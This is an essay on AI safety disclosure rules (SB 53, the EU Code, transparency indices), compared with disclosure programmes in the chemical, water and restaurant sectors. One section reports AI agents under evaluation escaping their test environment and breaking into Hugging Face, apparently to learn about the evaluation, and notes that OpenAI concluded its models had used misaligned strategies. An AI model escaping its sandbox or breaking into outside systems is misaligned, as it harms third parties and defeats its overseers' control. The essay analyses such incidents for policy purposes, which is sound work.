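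Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, looked at individual models instead. Their software searched for public documentation on 50 models, and three language models voted on whether each topic was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The evaluation cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60 percent. Deception scored worst, with the 50 models losing 148 of a possible 200 points (4 per model).

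The third score comes from the 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues. It rates companies on 100 questions about their openness, many of them about training data, computing power, and what happens to a model after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

| | Stelling and colleagues | Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 Transparency Index |
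|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | A company's standing framework | Public documentation of each model | A company's openness about its main model |
| Sample | 12 companies | 50 models | 13 companies |
| Who grades | Researchers | Three language models, by majority vote | Researchers |
| Anthropic | 34%, the highest | About 80% | In the middle |
| xAI | Between 8% and 34% | About 80% | 14 out of 100, joint lowest |

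xAI is therefore near the top of one list and at the bottom of another, and both scores could be right. A company can write at length about how its model refuses dangerous requests and reveal almost nothing about its training data. The graders also differ in how easily they give credit. A language model may accept a fluent paragraph as "detailed" when a specialist would ask where the numbers are.

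None of the three scores measures how safe a model is. The *Atlas* gives chemical, biological and nuclear risks 5 points out of 100, and cyber risk another 5, so a developer that wrote nothing about either could still score 90 percent. Templates scored for completeness have the same problem.

### No comparison before and after

The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues added new questions and new companies, including xAI. Some developers probably did become more secretive just as the EU Code arrived. The 2025 edition came out before SB 53 took effect.

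No published study appears to have graded the same developers' documents by the same criteria before and after either set of rules took effect. Stelling and colleagues provide a baseline for SB 53 because they graded companies' frameworks shortly before the law required them. Researchers could apply the same 65 criteria again in 2027. If the median score rose from 18 to 40 percent, the documents would have improved, though the rise might be partly due to public pressure or to rivals copying one another.

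Changes in safety practice would be harder to study. A researcher would want to know how many days each company spent testing, how often it delayed a release, and which safeguards it added. There is also no good comparison group, because nearly all the leading Western developers fall under both regimes and very few companies just below SB 53's $500 million revenue line train frontier models.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, so the documentation of these changes should soon improve.

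OpenAI's documents show how a rule can produce paperwork without an obvious effect on decisions. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new requirements and kept its older Preparedness Framework as well. In the new framework, OpenAI promises to put each new model in one of three tiers for each of the four risks named in the EU Code. Forlini reported that by mid-September OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for either. It had assessed both under the older framework.

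OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the older framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer one explains how its practices match the regulations. If that is accurate, the document it wrote for regulators describes safety decisions after the fact and does little to shape them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for information about the evaluation. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the incident as the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified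 from its models.

A careful reader could tell beforehand that OpenAI took loss of control seriously, because the Frontier Governance Framework listed it among its four risks. But the system cards for GPT-5.6 gave no tier for it, and the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of it. The reader therefore had no way to learn how likely OpenAI thought such an event was.

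No system card would have filled the gap, because OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to a research model it used only internally. Any assessment of that model's risks would have gone only to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES).

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident afterward because it fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The law does cover one kind of incident without injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state evidently didn't think the break-in qualified.

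Even a mandatory report would have gone to OES, and the public first learned most of what it knows because companies chose to disclose it. Constantin reported that OpenAI announced the incident itself and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days. The outside investigators also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group. InfoQ reports that they had six days on site.

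OpenAI's account also changed as it learned more. At first it saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, but it later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That is more worrying because the same tendency could appear again in another setting, even after the security hole is fixed. Someone who read only the first account would have got the milder explanation, though OpenAI may have believed it at the time.

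OpenAI deserves some credit for being open about this incident, but the outside victim could have gone public on its own. A company would find it much easier to keep quiet about an escape that stayed on its own computers, and outsiders can't tell how many of those there have been.

State officials then used their legal power to compel disclosure. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Attorney General opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena for more details. The state later sued, alleging that OpenAI had told investigators about roughly three times as many incidents as it had told the public.

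### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI changed its safety practices after the incident. In August, it found that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical level of cyber capability, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had better security controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company said stronger safeguards for training and testing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

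A published framework may have helped here. OpenAI had already written that a "Critical" model needs specified safeguards before development continues, so carrying on as before would have been embarrassing. But OpenAI made that commitment before SB 53, and it had just been through a public scandal. It's hard to say what it would have done without the scandal.

OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wants developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Its proposed definition covers only conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information, so an agent that broke only into its own developer's systems apparently wouldn't count. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules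 could also help OpenAI by holding back competitors, who may be less able to absorb the cost.

Governor Newsom also responded, ordering state agencies in September to draft new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut AI systems down (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). A bill, the ASSURE Act, followed. Disclosure therefore influenced policy in 2026, but much of the important disclosure was voluntary.

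### SB 53's first year

The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, published in November 2026, judges SB 53 by its aim of generating evidence for later laws, which is more modest than changing practice. That evidence is supposed to ease what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed.

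By that standard the law has a mixed record. Its frameworks and transparency reports gave the Midas Project something to check OpenAI against, which is more than outsiders had when such promises were purely voluntary. But the best-known incident of the year produced no mandatory report. The Carnegie report calls the law "a critical first step" but says California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

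The report is a guide to implementing laws like SB 53 and doesn't measure what developers now do differently. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group whose 2025 recommendations shaped SB 53, so the report isn't an outsider's assessment. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, is more critical and thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law. He has a stake in that judgment, but the state's interpretation of the July incident supports him on the reporting threshold.

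### When good documents protect weak practice

Documents could even make practice worse, because a company with an impressive framework faces less pressure to change anything else. The best-studied example comes from the chemical industry.

In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's main trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a program that required its members to pledge to follow principles and codes on health, safety and the environment. But for years members mostly assessed their own progress, and the association didn't punish those that fell short.

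Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They used pollution figures from about 3,600 US plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Once the program was running, members improved more slowly than nonmembers.

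King and Lenox couldn't assign companies to the program at random, so something else about the members might explain the gap. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for companies choosing to join, using later data and a statistical method designed for that problem. They estimated that the program raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside it. But their companion study found that the program greatly reduced accidents. Perhaps members took the safety codes more seriously because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly affects the neighbors.

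If that guess is right, developers will follow their frameworks most closely where a failure, such as the theft of model weights, would directly hurt the developers themselves. Readers have more reason to doubt commitments whose failure would mainly hurt other people.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how such documents gain authority. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure what compliance required. For *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman surveyed 346 US organizations and traced when they created antidiscrimination rules and offices to handle complaints. These structures let employers display commitment to the law, whether or not they changed who got hired. Edelman called this symbolic compliance, though the people running such an office may be entirely sincere.

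The structures then influenced the law. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analyzed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of a complaints procedure or written policy as evidence that the employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether it worked.

Something similar could happen with AI. If a model causes serious harm, the developer could tell a court that it followed the framework SB 53 requires, and the judge might not ask whether the framework was any good. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions such as pausing development. Such wording would make that defense easier.

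Some structures do change behavior, however. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 US workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management. The broadest gains came where employers made specific people responsible for progress, for example by appointing a committee or a full-time manager. AI companies' zeros for executive risk officers are therefore more worrying than most of their other low marks.

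### Disclosure that changed conduct

The pollution figures that exposed Responsible Care came from a mandatory disclosure program. Since the late 1980s, US plants above certain size limits have had to report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each plant's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases dropped by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

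Some of that reported drop may not be real. Companies estimate many of the figures themselves, and *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) found that government air monitors didn't always show the reductions companies had reported. Other environmental rules were also getting stricter over the same period.

Drinking water provides cleaner evidence. From the late 1990s, US water suppliers had to tell customers each year about contaminants and violations of health standards. Large suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts. They estimated that mailing the reports cut large suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 percent. Households can't easily switch water suppliers,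 so managers presumably acted because they were worried about complaints or local politicians.

Restaurant grades are the most famous case, though now a disputed one. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their last health inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent.

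Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data to re-examine the claim that grading reduced hospital admissions. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness was likely to fall anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same improvement. The higher inspection scores may still reflect cleaner kitchens, but the claim about hospital admissions no longer looks sound.

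### What separated the cases

| Case | What readers could see | Who produced the information | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, early years | Pledges and general principles | The companies | Slower progress on pollution, but fewer accidents |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical, for each plant | The companies, under a legal duty | Lower reported pollution, part of it doubtful |
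| Water reports | Contaminants and violations, for each supplier | The supplier, from tests required by law | Fewer violations |
| Restaurant grades | One letter on the door | County inspectors | Higher scores; effect on illness in dispute |

The clearest difference is that Responsible Care publicized intentions, while the other programs published named organizations' results in common units. An investor could compare two chemical companies and sell shares, and a mayor could see that the town's water had failed a test and call the supplier.

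AI risk documents currently look more like Responsible Care than the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory. They describe procedures, and where they give numbers, each developer usually picks its own tests and thresholds. The annual incident summary under SB 53 will cover actual events but won't name companies. Investors knew which shares to sell in 1989 because the EPA published data on individual companies rather than only national totals.

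AI catastrophes can't be measured in pounds, as chemical releases are, and waiting for enough of them to compare would be unacceptable. Developers could instead report lesser events that happen more often, such as agents leaving their test environments or days when a safeguard was switched off by mistake. Regulators would have to define these events first. Otherwise, a company could improve its record by changing what it counts, much as a chemical plant could leave the inventory by dropping just below the reporting limit.

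A raw count would also punish the companies that look hardest. Suppose two developers each run a million agent tasks. The first monitors all of them and finds 80 escapes. The second monitors a tenth of them and finds 20. The second seems four times safer, but its rate is

20 / 100,000 = 200 per million monitored tasks,

compared with 80 for the first. Even that comparison assumes that the second developer chose which tasks to monitor at random. A useful disclosure rule would therefore ask how much each company monitored, and how it chose, as well as what it found.
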